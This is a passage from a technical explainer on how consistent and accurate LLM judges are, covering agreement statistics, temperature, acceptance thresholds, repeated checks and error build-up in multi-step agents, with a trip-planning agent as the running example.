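Self-assessment did not help by itself. When Lee and colleagues kept the review but removed both the penalty for repeated reviews and the reward for useful ones, performance peaked partway through training and then fell sharply. Training that doesn't reward accurate reviews does little to make them accurate. Reducing the weight of the change term from 0.5 to 0.2 had a similar effect: the validation score reached 55.5 and then dropped to 42.6.

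ReSeek, an earlier method, has the agent judge its progress during the search instead of afterwards. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it averaged 30.8%, below the averages of two agents with no review step, and its scores fell towards zero late in training. They attribute this to the judgements it adds at every turn, which keep lengthening the text the model has to read. Their setup allowed up to 32 turns and included questions that need long searches, so the result does not show that ReSeek fails on the shorter searches common in earlier work.

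Some of the advantage of self-assessment comes from keeping training stable. Lee and colleagues compared their self-assessment method with ordinary reinforcement learning at three stages of training on Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary version scored 52.3, 51.3 and then 44.4, while the self-assessment version rose from 51.2 to 54.3. The final gap was 9.9 points, but the ordinary version's best score was only two points below the self-assessment version's final score.

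## How verdicts vary between runs and what acceptance thresholds do

If the judge rejects the trip planner's Thursday evening plan, it may approve the same plan when the planner sends exactly the same request again. The judge is also a language model, so random draws and rounding can change its verdicts just as they change the plans. Most of these changes are small, but if an agent books any trip that scores 7 or more, a small change in the score can determine whether it books the trip.

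### Repeatability and accuracy

Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it is given the same candidate again, and accuracy is how often the verdict is right. A judge that approves every plan is perfectly repeatable but useless for telling good plans from bad ones. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) was an early proposal to measure how consistent a judge is across repeated runs, as well as how often it agrees with people.

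The simplest measure of repeatability is raw agreement, the share of candidates on which two runs give the same verdict. It makes a judge look better than it is if one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a judge checks the same 100 plans twice:

| | Second run approves | Second run rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First run approves** | 85 | 5 |
| **First run rejects** | 5 | 5 |

The runs agree on 90 plans, but the second run confirmed only half of the first run's ten rejections. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

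kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two runs were unrelated. Each run approves 90% of the plans, so p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which both runs use one label 95% of the time. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

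The same correction applies when researchers compare a judge's verdicts with people's. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that 85% agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance explains only part of this drop, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 if the three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common. The rest probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out and the kappa apparently includes.

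Nearly all the studies in this section tested judges on work by other models or by people. The causes of variation also apply to self-judgement, because a model samples the tokens of its verdict in the same way whoever wrote the plan. The arithmetic of thresholds applies too, but the measured rates may not. For example, a model that judges its own mistakes plausible could approve a faulty plan every time, which would make its verdicts more repeatable but less accurate.

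### How often verdicts change

Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open-weight models decide whether news summaries matched their articles, and repeated the test three times with the same settings. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two runs. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8. Each accuracy figure is the average of a model's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones.

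| Judge | Alpha | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three runs | Accuracy without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

A verdict produced without sampling seems to be about as accurate as a single sampled verdict, while a vote among three is one to three points better. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling harms accuracy, but the losses are between 0.2 and 0.7 points, no larger than the normal variation between single runs.

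Verdicts were less stable when the judges chose between two chatbot conversations. Qwen3, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the pairs.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare an answer from GPT-4o-mini with one from GPT-4o on 29 tasks, repeating each comparison 50 times. One of the two answers GPT-4o-mini judged was therefore its own. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's majority verdict for that task. The medians were lower, at 4% and 6%, because a few tasks produced most of the minority verdicts. For 28% of the tasks, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority.

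These figures are lower than the chance that two single runs disagree. If a judge approves a plan with probability q on each run, two independent runs disagree with probability

2q(1 − q)

because either the first approves and the second rejects, or the reverse. A judge that goes against its own majority 14% of the time on some plan will therefore give different verdicts in 24% of pairs of runs.

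Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers to make the test hard, and changed the order of the answers between trials. Some of the variation in verdicts may therefore come from the order instead of random sampling. Order could also explain why GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on one task still split evenly at temperature zero, since a judge that always picked the first answer would produce that split.

Newer models are more stable. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly on judging whether text was unsafe, offensive or written by AI. The researchers repeated the request, added a meaningless string of characters to the prompt, or reversed the order of two arguments. On average, this changed between 2% and 9% of each model's verdicts, even though the researchers had picked borderline items. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a judge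 checked the citations in legal reports, and two rounds of scores agreed with a kappa of 0.95. Verdicts on whether a flight lands before two o'clock should be similarly stable, but verdicts on whether a hostel is "quiet enough" should vary much more.

### What temperature does to a judge

Suppose a judge answers with a single token and, at T = 1, approves a certain plan with probability 0.8. The temperature formula gives its chance of approving the same plan at other settings:

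| Temperature | Chance of approval | Two runs disagree | Two runs disagree, with top-p at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 11% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 67% | 44% | 44% |

Approval remains the most likely verdict at every temperature, so raising the temperature affects how consistent the verdicts are more than which one wins a vote. At T = 0.5, the probability of approval alone exceeds the top-p cut-off of 0.9, so the software removes the option of rejecting. An agent that measured confidence by the share of approvals over many runs would then get 100%, even though the model gave rejection some probability.

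*The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) tested six temperatures from 0.01 to 3, with ten runs at each and top-p fixed at 0.95. The table shows results for Qwen3-Next-80B, which compared pairs of chatbot answers and either gave a verdict immediately or explained its reasons first. Repeatability is the share of consecutive runs with the same verdict.

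| Temperature | Prompt | Repeatability | Agreement with people | Unreadable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Verdict only | 98% | 61% | 0% |
| | Reasons first | 94% | 59% | 4% |
| 1 | Verdict only | 96% | 62% | 0% |
| | Reasons first | 90% | 59% | 6% |
| 3 | Verdict only | 84% | 59% | 7% |
| | Reasons first | 66% | 53% | 37% |

As temperature rose from 0.01 to 1, repeatability fell by two to four points and agreement with people hardly changed. Verdicts were less repeatable when the model also wrote out its reasons, since a different word early in the explanation can lead to a different conclusion. The step-by-step checks that made Gemini 1.5 Pro a better judge of its own plans have the same drawback, though their gain in accuracy was far larger than this loss in repeatability.

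Verdicts based on scores varied more between runs than direct comparisons did. At a temperature of 1, Gemma 3 27B repeated 99% of its verdicts when it compared two answers directly, and 87% when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 10 and a program picked the higher score. A one-point change in either score can create or break a tie.

In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) found that the effect of temperature on score variation depends on the model. Five models scored answers from a company's chatbot ten times at temperatures of 0 and 1. Setting the temperature to 0 removed almost all of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and much of it in GPT-4o's. It hardly reduced the variation for Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores became more variable. Completeness scores were less stable than those for relevance and accuracy, the other two criteria.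 A trip planner's judge faces the same difficulty when deciding whether a plan leaves anything out.

Average scores barely depended on temperature in Lau's test. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 11 judges of student essays and likewise found about the same average strictness at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, although the higher setting caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2's average marking error without a reference solution stayed between 18.5% and 19.7% at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Adding a correct solution to the prompt cut the error to about 11%, and adding a false one raised it to about 36%. A developer who wants more accurate verdicts should therefore work on the material given to the judge before adjusting its temperature.

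### When temperature zero doesn't help or isn't available

A developer may not know what temperature a judge is using. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined a program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that uses a language model to decide whether other models pass safety tests. The program never set a temperature, so the company hosting the judge applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on some borderline items reached about 50%, the rate expected from random verdicts.

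Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation in verdicts but didn't remove it. The verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs, even when a top-k of 1 forced the software to take the most likely token each time. Rounding differences on a busy server can cause this. Because Tamba studied borderline items, the result doesn't show how common such changes are in ordinary use.

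Some newer models can't be set to temperature zero. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting. Kimi K2.6 rejects requests at temperature zero, according to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026). *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports that Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 for Gemini 3 and warns that lower values may harm performance on complex tasks.

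In *Beyond Unit Tests* (November 2026), several models each graded 23 students' programming homework five times. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, gave 65% of the students the same score every time, and no student's scores differed by more than one point. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, gave only 13% the same score every time, and one student's scores differed by five points. The two models differ in much more than temperature, so temperature may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, a developer using a model like GPT-5 has to control the variation by repeating the check or leaving a margin around the threshold.

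### Repeatable mistakes

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study by Norman and colleagues, but also one of the worst. The study collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models at temperature zero and tested 16 of the models for repeatability. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average repeatability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on MT-Bench. But it chose the answer in one position in the prompt about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both. On JudgeBench, its kappa with the correct verdicts was only 0.289.

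A judge can also be both repeatable and accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a repeatability of about 0.98 on both tests and chose the correct answer in 96% of the JudgeBench comparisons that had a winner. A developer can't tell from repeatability alone whether a judge is more like Gemini 3.1 Pro or Qwen 3 8B, so they need to test it on some candidates with known outcomes.

Better evidence can make a judge both more consistent and less likely to pass wrong work. In *RubricCraft* (2026), a judge graded spreadsheet work three times. With the paper's own grading criteria, between 14.5% and 16.5% of the pass-or-fail verdicts changed between gradings, and the judge passed 43% to 62% of the wrong spreadsheets. Showing the judge the results of recalculating the spreadsheets reduced the changes by about half and the false passes by about a third.

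### How a threshold magnifies small differences

An acceptance threshold turns a score into a yes or a no, so two nearly identical scores can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a judge's scores for one trip plan are normally distributed with a mean of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, slightly less than the 0.6 that Yagubyan measured on a 10-point scale. If the threshold is 7, the plan passes 65.5% of the time, and two runs give opposite decisions about 45% of the time (2 × 0.655 × 0.345).

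| Average score | Chance of reaching 7 | Two runs give opposite decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 2% | 4% |
| 6.5 | 16% | 27% |
| 7.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 7.2 | 66% | 45% |
| 7.5 | 84% | 27% |
| 8.0 | 98% | 4% |

Only plans near the threshold are affected, but an agent may have many of those if its judge gives most plans a 7 or an 8. Averaging several scores reduces the variation, but only slowly. The standard deviation of an average of n independent scores is that of a single score divided by the square root of n, so averaging five scores reduces it from 0.5 to 0.22. Two such averages for the 7.2 plan would still lead to opposite decisions 30% of the time, compared with about 4% for averages of 25 scores.

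A noisy judge may still rank plans well. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The standard deviation of its scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. If the scores for the 7.2 plan varied by these amounts, two runs would lead to opposite decisions 0.4%, 46% and 49% of the time. But the judge's average scores ranked the responses equally well at all three temperatures. An agent that averages a few scores per plan and picks the plan with the highest average could therefore use a temperature at which decisions based on a fixed threshold would be almost arbitrary.

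### Asking again until the judge approves

An agent might recheck a rejected plan in case the judge was wrong. If it stops at the first approval, it gives every bad plan several chances to pass. Take GPT-4's error rates from the 2024 Blocksworld tests, in which it approved 18.6% of wrong plans and 84.5% of correct ones. If the errors in repeated checks are independent, a wrong plan passes at least one of five checks with probability 1 − (1 − 0.186)^5, or about 64%. Other ways of combining the five verdicts give very different results:

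| Rule | Wrong plans approved | Correct plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 18.6% | 84.5% |
| Any of five checks approves | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three of five approve | 4.8% | 97% |
| All five approve | 0.02% | 43% |

The majority rule improves on a single check in both columns. Requiring all five approvals almost eliminates bad bookings but discards more than half of the good plans, which may be acceptable when a failed trip is very expensive. The agent must fix the number of checks in advance, because adding checks until the plan is approved gives the results in the second row.

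All of these figures assume that the judge's errors are independent from one run to the next. If the judge approves 18.6% of wrong plans because it misreads those particular plans every time, any of the four rules will approve 18.6%. Real judges are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a judge always approves 10% of wrong plans and approves each of the other wrong plans 9.6% of the time, which also averages 18.6%. A majority vote of five lowers the false positive rate to about 11%, and more votes cannot bring it below 10%.

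*LLM Judges as Raters* describes the general problem with repeated runs: "replication sharpens a biased estimate." *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (October 2026), which had language models vote on behalf of individual people, came close to the worst case. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the groups it represented worst.

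Yagubyan's advice on the number of votes has the same limit. On average, a judge needed 11 votes to match its own 50-vote majority 95% of the time, and even 50 votes were not enough for the least stable half of the tasks. These figures measure how quickly the verdict settles, so if the majority is wrong, taking 11 votes is more likely to produce the wrong verdict than taking one.

Votes from different models help less than independent votes would, because the models' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. In *Jagged Judges*, a split among the nine models' first verdicts was a better predictor of which verdicts would later change than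 repeated runs of one model were.

*Jagged Judges* also tested whether judges change their verdicts when challenged, rather than just asked again. The challenges were expressions of doubt, counterarguments, and claims that experts or other reviewers disagreed. Depending on the model, they changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, and 56% to 63% of the changes were away from the correct answer. If a judge was right 60% of the time on a yes-no task and reversed verdicts at random, about 60% of its reversals would also be away from the correct answer, so the challenges seem to have added pressure but little information. An agent that asks "Are you sure?" after rejections but not approvals biases the outcome towards approval.

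### Setting a threshold from costs

A threshold of 7 out of 10 is usually a guess. If the judge gives a probability of success, a developer can work out the threshold from what a good or bad plan is worth. Let p be the probability that the plan works, b the benefit if it does, and c the harm if it doesn't. If doing nothing costs nothing, the average gain from acting is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when

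p > c / (b + c)

Suppose a successful trip is worth $200 to the traveller after all expenses, and a failed one wastes the whole $400. The agent should book only if the chance of success exceeds 400/600, or 67%. If the traveller could cancel for $50, the threshold would be 50/250, or 20%. The threshold applied to the same judge should therefore vary with the kind of action and be highest for actions the agent can't undo.

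If the probabilities are accurate, changes in the verdict near this threshold cost little on average. For example, booking a trip with a 68% chance of success gains an average of only $8. Two travellers with the same request may still get different answers, which could matter for other reasons. Lau raises this concern about companies that use such scores to decide how to handle customers' questions.

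Overconfidence does far more damage than random variation. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% worked. If a trip planner with the same error booked trips at a threshold of 67%, its estimates would imply an average gain of $38 per trip, but it would lose an average of $190. If the judge is overconfident but ranks plans well, the developer can use past results to find the stated probability above which 67% of plans worked, and make that the threshold. It might be as high as 95%. This fails if the judge gives good and bad plans similar probabilities.

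Many agents can also ask a person. Suppose the traveller can check a plan for $20 worth of time and always spots a bad one. Checking is better than booking unchecked when the expected harm, (1 − p) × $400, is more than $20, so when p is below 95%. It is better than dropping the plan when the expected benefit, p × $200, is more than $20, so when p is above 10%. The agent should drop plans below 10%, ask about those between 10% and 95%, and book the rest. Overconfidence is most harmful at the upper limit, because the agent books a bad plan wrongly rated at 96% without the only check that would have caught it.

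### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

Conformal prediction also lets a developer choose a threshold without relying on the judge's probabilities. Suppose the agent should approve at most 10% of wrong plans. The developer collects 99 plans known to be wrong, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the 90th score, and the agent approves only plans that score higher.

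This works because the score of a new wrong plan of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places among the other 99 scores. Only ten of those places are above the 90th score, so the plan has at most a 10% chance of passing, however badly calibrated the judge is. If the judge is poor, the threshold will be so high that few good plans pass either.

The more common version produces a set of possible scores. The developer compares the judge's scores with human ones on labelled examples and finds a margin of error wide enough to cover the difference on, say, 90% of the examples. If that margin is one point, a plan that the judge scores 4 out of 5 gets the set {3, 4, 5}. A cautious agent would act only if every score in the set is high enough.

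Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, applied this method to four judges that scored news summaries from 1 to 5. A wide set is a sign that the judgement is unreliable. On average, the sets contained about three of the five possible scores for relevance and about 3.9 for coherence. The guarantee held in every case, but it was of little use for fluency and factual consistency, where the sets contained about 4.9 scores and so ruled out almost nothing.

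The guarantee applies on average across all plans, so an agent could approve 2% of wrong plans for simple trips and 30% for complicated ones and still meet a 10% limit. It also requires the labels to be correct and new plans to resemble the labelled ones. A new model, a new judging prompt or harder requests can invalidate it.

Even if an agent approves at most 10% of wrong plans, more than 10% of the plans it approves can fail, because that share also depends on how often the planner is wrong. If 60 of 100 plans are wrong and the agent approves six of those and 20 of the 40 good ones, 23% of the approved plans will fail.

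The guarantee also applies only to one score for one plan. If an agent writes eight plans and keeps the one with the highest score, a wrong plan is more likely to pass. When all eight are wrong and their scores are independent, at least one passes 57% of the time. The developer can correct for this by running the same eight-plan procedure on past requests and setting the threshold from the highest score in each batch where all eight plans were wrong.

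## How errors build up across a multi-step agent

An agent that relies on a judge many times in a row can fail most tasks even if the judge approves only a few wrong plans. Booking the San Francisco trip might take 20 steps, including searches, comparisons, payments and messages. The agent proposes each step, judges it, carries it out and builds the next one on the result.

### Where variation enters

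A single word can send two runs to different web pages, as when the trip planner writes "Thursday" on one run and "Friday" on another. The judge may also reject a query on one run that it approved on another, and prices may change between runs even when the query stays the same. By the fifth step, the agent may be comparing hostels on one run and looking up trains from the airport on the other.

Hydari and Iqbal describe this loop as a sequence of state, output, action, observation and new state. The table adapts their list of where variation enters and adds the judge.

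| Source of variation | Example | How to hold it fixed in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The model writes a different query | Save the candidate and reuse it |
| Verdict | The judge rejects a hostel it approved before | Average several verdicts |
| Handling of the output | A badly formatted booking request triggers a retry | Keep the same formatting rules and time limits |
| Tool result | The morning flight has sold out | Replay a recorded result |
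| Context for the next step | The model sees different search results | Save and restore the whole context |

Repeated runs of an agent on the same task usually diverge early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) covers 60,000 runs of three open-weight models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs per task in each of 12 setups. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. This single pair can't prove that the difference in wording decided the outcome, because the runs also differed at many later points.

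Early mistakes can also persist unnoticed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong ID or a missing filter stays in an agent's working files, where later steps treat it as correct. If the trip planner records a two o'clock meeting as three o'clock, the judge will keep approving the flight that lands at 1.40, because it checks the flight against the wrong time in the notes.

### A task with 20 steps

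Suppose a task takes 20 steps, 90% of the steps a model proposes are correct, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Without a judge, the probability that all 20 steps are correct is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

Now suppose a judge checks each proposed step, approving 98% of correct steps and 40% of wrong ones. When it rejects a step, the model proposes another until the judge approves one. Out of 1,000 proposals, the judge approves 882 of the 900 correct ones and 40 of the 100 wrong ones. So 40 of the 922 approved steps, or 4.3%, are wrong, and the probability that all 20 steps are correct is (882/922)^20, or 41%.

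The judge more than triples the success rate, and the agent needs only about 22 proposals to complete 20 steps, but it still fails more than half the time. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Setup | Approved steps that are wrong | All 20 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 10% | 12% |
| The judge described above | 4.3% | 41% |
| The judge approves every correct step | 4.3% | 42% |
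| The judge approves 20% of wrong steps, not 40% | 2.2% | 64% |
| The model proposes correct steps 95% of the time | 2.1% | 65% |

When the judge rejects a correct step, the agent only has to retry it, so removing those errors hardly helps. But halving the rate at which the judge accepts wrong steps helps about as much as halving the model's own errors.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around to find how long a task can be. If each step is correct with probability p, the chance of completing the task falls to s after about

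ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. An agent with 90% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 7 steps, and the judge extends this to about 16. At 99% accuracy the figure is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. An improvement that looks tiny in a test of single steps can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

These figures are based on three assumptions: every proposal has the same chance of being correct, whatever happened before; the judge's errors are independent; and the agent never repairs a wrong step once the judge has approved it.

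### When steps are not independent

If the judge shares all of the model's mistakes, it approves every wrong step and the success rate drops back to 12%. The same can happen with a judge that catches 60% of wrong steps. Suppose that at one step in ten, the model proposes the same wrong action on every retry. If the agent retries until approval and the judge assesses each attempt independently, the judge will eventually approve the wrong action, and the success rate is again 12%. With a limit of three attempts, the judge would still approve 78% of these wrong actions, but the agent would stop at the rest instead of making a bad booking.

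Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. If the model gets every step right on the easier half of tasks and 80% of steps right on the harder half, its average accuracy per step is still 90%. But without a judge, the agent now completes 51% of its tasks instead of 12%. Average accuracy per step therefore isn't enough to work out how many tasks an agent will complete.

When mistakes do vary between attempts, voting on each step can be very effective. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At each move, their program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a vote is correct with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with each other, the correct answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

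p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p at 0.9 and k at 3, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time. The 20-step task would succeed 97% of the time, using about 3.7 votes per step on average. The loop with the judge uses about 2.2 requests per step, counting proposals and verdicts.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because the prompt included the strategy, each request needed only the current position and the previous move, and correct answers matched exactly. Even so, the errors weren't fully independent. In the complete run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected from independent errors, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, which they took as signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

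An agent's own mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a supplied list and keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were free of errors after 15 turns. The researchers then altered the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without reasoning, removing old answers from the history helped, while asking them to verify their answers only partly solved the problem.

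In the 20-step example, one mistake ruins the task, so a second makes no difference. A second mistake does matter when the agent could otherwise recover from the first. If the trip planner later repairs half the wrong steps the judge approved, its success rate rises from 41% to 64%. A model that repeats its past mistakes loses much of this benefit.

Tests on complete tasks show how rough such calculations are. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on those that take two hours or more. They treated a long task as roughly four short ones in a row, which predicts that Qwen3 30B's success should fall from 75.8% to 33%. It fell to 22%. The same calculation predicts that DeepSeek V3's success should fall from 92.9% to 74%, but it fell only to 85%.

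Khanal and colleagues attribute the steeper declines to errors that lead to further errors. That can't be the whole explanation if every part of a task has to be correct, because the first error already makes the task fail. The long tasks may also have contained harder steps. And the time a person needs doesn't measure the number of steps well, since some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes took an agent only four to eight tool calls.

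### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is coverage applied to whole runs. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of m test runs on a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. Suppose the agent books a trip correctly in seven of ten test runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of these runs. One choice contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 99% and pass^3 is 29%.

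Pass@k is useful when failed attempts do no harm and there is a way to identify a successful one, such as running a program's tests. Pass^k is more relevant to an agent that spends money without supervision, because a later success doesn't undo a bad booking.

Suppose one agent always succeeds on the same 60 of 100 trip requests, while another has a 60% chance on every request. Both score about 60% in a single run, so one run per task isn't enough to distinguish them. Over five runs, the first agent's pass@5 (the share of requests where at least one run succeeds) and pass^5 (the share where all five succeed) are both still 60%. The second agent's pass@5 is about 99% and its pass^5 about 8%.

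Real agents fall between these extremes. In one setup tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, a coding model called DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per run on average. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5), so about 37% were solved in some runs but not others. If every task had been equally hard, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 would have been 0.5%. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test of customer-service agents in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of tasks in a single run but on only 25% in all eight runs.

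### Why one run says little about an agent

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 agent setups ten times, and the best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, where Qwen3-32B ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% in one setup. Each score is an average over 500 tasks, which hides much of the variation. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, but it would be about 7.5 points if the same agent were tested on only 20 similar tasks.

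Results on a single task can vary far more. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on one run and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 all three times.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured how such variation affects comparisons between versions of an agent. A coding agent had to find and operate a specialised model for each of four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. The researchers varied the information in the prompt, the use of reasoning, the instructions to verify answers, the time limit and the language model, and ran each of the 432 combinations five times per task. In 42% of cases, the same combination submitted an answer on some runs but ran out of time on others.

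Scores also varied when the agent did finish. On the three tasks where the specialised model was better than the language model, and counting only runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46% of the variance in scores. The other 54% came from repeating the same configuration. If r is the share explained by real differences, the reliability of an average over n runs is

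n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

One run has a reliability of r = 0.46, and five runs together reach 0.81, just above the usual standard of 0.8. The study's conclusion that comparing configurations takes about five runs of each is based on this.

Five runs is the average for these tasks and doesn't hold for all others. Including every run that submitted an answer raises it to about six. Among genuine attempts, each of the three tasks needed four to eight runs, but a set of astronomy questions where the configurations hardly differed needed 54. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a two-point difference between two coding agents takes nine complete runs of the benchmark per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36.

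*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a fixed total number of runs, spreading them over as many tasks as possible gives the most precise estimate of average performance. But measuring an agent's consistency requires repeated runs of the same task. On the hardest GAIA questions, which require tools, differences between attempts at the same question accounted for about 70% of the variance in GPT-4o's results and 37% in GPT-5's. Accuracy was 7% for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-5.

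Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found less improvement across 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times and measured consistency as the average of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of successful runs on a task. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Consistency stayed low even as accuracy rose, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. The formula accounts for some of this, since an agent that always fails scores a perfect 1 and loses points when it begins to succeed occasionally. A developer should therefore read consistency alongside pass^k, which rises only when the agent succeeds.

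### Finding the source of the instability

A developer can find out whether the model's proposals or the judge's verdicts cause the variation by holding one fixed and repeating the other. The test should start from a saved point in a run, so that the context and search results are the same each time.

To measure the judge's random variation, a developer can save one plan for each of, say, 20 requests and have the judge assess each plan ten times. Any change in the verdict on a plan must come from the judge. To measure the variation between plans, the developer then has the model write ten new plans for each request. A fixed seed doesn't remove the judge's random variation here, because its input changes with each plan. Averaging several verdicts on each plan removes most of that variation, so the remaining differences come mostly from the plans.

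With numerical scores, subtracting variances separates the variation due to the judge from the variation due to the plans. Suppose repeated scores for the same plan have a standard deviation of 0.6, while single scores for newly written plans have a standard deviation of 1.0. The total variance is then 1.00, of which the judge accounts for 0.36 and the plans for the other 0.64, a standard deviation of 0.8.

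In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) similarly separated the sources of variation in scores given to chatbot answers. Five models each wrote ten answers to each of 80 questions, and all five scored every answer from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.2's answers, writing a new answer contributed 0.08 to the variance in scores, and switching judges contributed 0.34. Another 0.56 came from the judges' random variation and their reactions to particular answers combined. Each judge scored each answer only once, so the experiment can't separate these two sources. The test described above repeats the verdicts for this reason.

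Scores can vary more between judge models than between repeated runs of one judge. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses, scores from three judges for the same outputs varied two to four times as much as repeated scores from one judge. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), generating new answers with five seeds changed average quality scores little, but using another judge reversed the order of two models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that more repetitions won't remove differences between judges.

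The following table uses invented results for four trip planners. The first two percentage columns show how often a verdict differed from the most common verdict for that request.

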